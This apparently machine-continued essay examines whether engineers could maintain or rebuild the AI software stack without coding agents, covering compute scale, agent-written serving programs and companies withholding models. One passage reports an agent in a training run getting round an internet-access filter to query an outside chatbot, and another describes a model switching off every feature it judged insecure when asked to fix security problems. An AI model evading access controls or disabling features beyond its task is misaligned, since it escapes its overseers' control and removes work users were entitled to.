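Future versions of tinygrad may also contain AI-written code. WordSpike's *George Hotz* (2026), an automatic summary of a video from February, reports that Hotz uses Claude on the project and checks its code for duplication and needless fallbacks. If the summary is right, he is supervising an agent in a codebase he knows thoroughly, which a newcomer could not do.

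### Why a small success proves little about a frontier run

Training the smallest GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 440,000 times as many. Training at that larger scale causes problems that never occur in small projects.

Training commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and other running values. The full-size GPT-2 needs about 26 GB, which fits on one H100, so the model doesn't have to be split. By the same rule, DeepSeek-V3 would need nearly 11 TB, or the memory of more than 130 H100s, before counting any intermediate results. DeepSeek's engineers had to split the model across GPUs and write the code that moves data between the parts.

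Small runs also rarely break. At the failure rate derived from Llama 3's training, a 90-minute run on eight chips has about a 1 in 4,200 chance of being interrupted. Someone could therefore finish many llm.c runs without finding out whether the program recovers properly from a dead GPU.

A better test could come from Hotz's company, which has a contract with AMD to train Llama 405B on AMD's MI350X for MLPerf, an industry benchmark. The outcome isn't clear. AMD's own entries in June 2026 covered three smaller tasks, according to Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission*. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026) describes that round as the first in which AMD's training entries included a run across several machines, which trained an image model on 512 GPUs. Meta has trained on more AMD chips than that, so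 the hardware can support larger runs. But even with its own software and engineers, AMD took until 2026 to enter a run with one thirty-second as many GPUs as Meta used for Llama 3.

Nobody is known to have trained a frontier model on a stack written from scratch without vendor software. Even DeepSeek relied on Nvidia's closed `ptxas` assembler. Google comes closest to having a complete stack of its own, because it designs both the TPU and its compiler. People wrote the original stack before AI agents were useful, so the task is within human ability. But it took chip makers, universities and AI companies most of two decades, and each group built on the others' work.

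There is no good estimate of how long a full rebuild would take. Anthropic's estimate of six to twelve months for dozens of engineers covered only getting one model running, with AMD's compiler, driver and libraries already available. A team that had to write those too would almost certainly need years, even with the published code and papers to guide it.

### What a team would inherit from agents

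A team might not have to start from nothing, because the agents' code would still be there. That code might resemble the output of VibeServe, a University of Washington system in which agents wrote whole programs for serving language models, each for a single combination of model, chip and workload (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026).

A user supplies the model, a slow but correct reference implementation, an accuracy test and a speed benchmark. One agent chooses the next improvement, another writes it, a third checks it for errors and cheating, and a fourth measures the speed. The agents build only on versions that pass the accuracy test.

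| Task | Chip | Compared with | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat, Llama 8B | H100 | vLLM | About equal |
| Chat with a 397-billion-parameter model | Four AMD MI300As | SGLang, after agents had adapted it | 2.33 times |
| Code editing with a predicted answer | H100 | vLLM | 5.95 times |
| Requests that share a very long prompt | Nvidia L4 | vLLM | 3.45 times |
| Live speech recognition | Nvidia L4 | A vLLM plugin | 1.69 times |
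| Writing structured data | MacBook | Apple-chip library | 2.6 times |
| Generating images | MacBook | PyTorch reference | 6.27 times |
| Generating images | H100 | PyTorch reference | 1.27 times |

In their post on the kernel contest, Kamahori and colleagues gave the gains from six earlier case studies of unusual deployments as 1.69 to 6.27 times. That range leaves out the smaller gain for images on the H100, and some of the baselines were weak. The code editor was only twice as fast as vLLM when vLLM used a standard method for guessing several tokens ahead, and there was no tuned serving program to compare the image model with.

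If a company lost access to the agents, its programs would keep running, but people would have to fix faults and adapt the programs when the model, chip or workload changed. They could switch to vLLM for Llama on the H100 and lose almost nothing, but they would have no ready replacement for the programs that run the large model on AMD's chips. The released version of SGLang had no kernel that could use that model's 4-bit weights on that chip, so agents had to write one before the comparison could begin.

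The agents' program for another model on AMD's MI250 had about 14,000 lines. At the 200 lines an hour assumed earlier, one expert would need 70 hours to read it. A company with ten such programs would need 700 hours of reading, whereas vLLM's users can share the work of understanding one program.

The agents' code may also be harder to take apart. On the MI250, their program produced 1,375 tokens a second, compared with 815 for a version of SGLang that other agents improved in the same time. Much of the gain came from merging steps that SGLang keeps in separate components, so that about ten kernels did the work of dozens. An engineer can often repair one of SGLang's components without knowing the rest, but changing a merged kernel requires understanding everything it does. Kamahori and colleagues say they have not measured how easy the programs are to maintain.

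The team would inherit useful records, including every accepted version, a list of attempted improvements and notes on what had failed. It would also have the agents' reference library, 82 files distilled from vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and published research. Without that library, the agents reached about 1,100 tokens a second on the H100 task instead of roughly 10,000. This is good evidence that engineers had already put much of their knowledge into code and papers. People could study the same files. But if companies replaced the shared programs with private ones, fewer people would maintain the code needed to make the next library.

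Agents often maintain the code too. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), says the safeguards around the company's AI-written code include tests and daily fuzzing run by Claude, along with automated reviews and rewriting. Without them, he says, a company can end up with "a mess that is hard to maintain". Engineers who took over such code without AI would also have to replace those checks.

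### When companies withheld their strongest models

Companies restricted their own strongest models several times in 2026. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had a critical level of hacking ability, so it paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*).

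OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got round a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India report *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. A model without tools can still suggest code in a chat, but it can't edit files, compile a kernel or time it. Engineers who had used those models as coding agents would have had to switch to weaker ones or do the work themselves. It isn't clear which they did, or how much it slowed them down.

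Companies can also lose access for commercial reasons. In August OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, whose agents had optimised kernels with Nvidia, because SpaceX had bought Cursor.

These cases are strong evidence that a developer can lose its best agents at short notice. They are much weaker evidence that people will ever have to work with no AI at all, since each one involved particular models or a single supplier. A company in that position could turn to older models or to code that people wrote earlier, but how well this would work depends on why it had stopped using the strongest model:

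| Reason | Would an older model help? | Would saved human-written code help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model is too dangerous to give tools | Yes | Probably not needed |
| The supplier has cut off access | Yes, from another supplier or as a downloaded copy | Probably not needed |
| The model may have tampered with the stack | Yes, if it runs on software known to be clean | Yes, if it predates the tampering |
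| A fault in the stack affects every model | Only if it runs on different software | Yes, if it predates the fault |
| The company no longer trusts any AI | No | Yes, if people can still maintain it |

A kernel team that lost access to the newest model could still get a great deal of help from older ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote the University of Washington's prize-winning kernels in the spring, and both had successors by autumn. Opus 4.6, which is older still, wrote the attention kernel that beat FlashAttention-4. Losing the newest model would set a team back by months rather than years.

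A new model may still work poorly on code that another model wrote. Willison (2026) describes a team that let Anthropic's Fable 5 develop a computer game with very little supervision. Opus 5.5 could not quite continue the work with so little supervision. When the team asked GPT-6 Astra to fix security problems, it switched off every feature it classified as insecure. This is only slight evidence about kernels because it comes from one game, though neither replacement was a weak model.

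People can choose which date's version of saved code to use. If agents were of little use to Karpathy in October 2025, most AI software from before then is probably human-written, and its version history is public. Small projects are especially useful starting points. According to Tom's Hardware, the AMD vice president whose agent wrote a driver took the idea from tinygrad's driver.

Keeping new code free of AI takes a deliberate policy. SQLite, a widely used database, does not accept code written by agents (Willison, 2026). Its developers will look at an outsider's change as a demonstration, then write their own version. SQLite is not part of the AI stack, but a kernel library that adopted the same rule would need enough experts to implement every good idea by hand.

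Using old code also requires keeping old chips, because the fastest kernels often don't run on the next generation. A company that kept a few hundred H100s and their 2025 software could train and test modest models without any AI-written code. That software would be little help to a company that had replaced all its H100s, unless it still employed people who could adapt the kernels.

A company could test whether its engineers can repair the stack without AI by planting a fault in a saved version and asking them to get a small model training again. It would have to enforce the ban on AI, which Shen and Tamkin found hard in their early trials.
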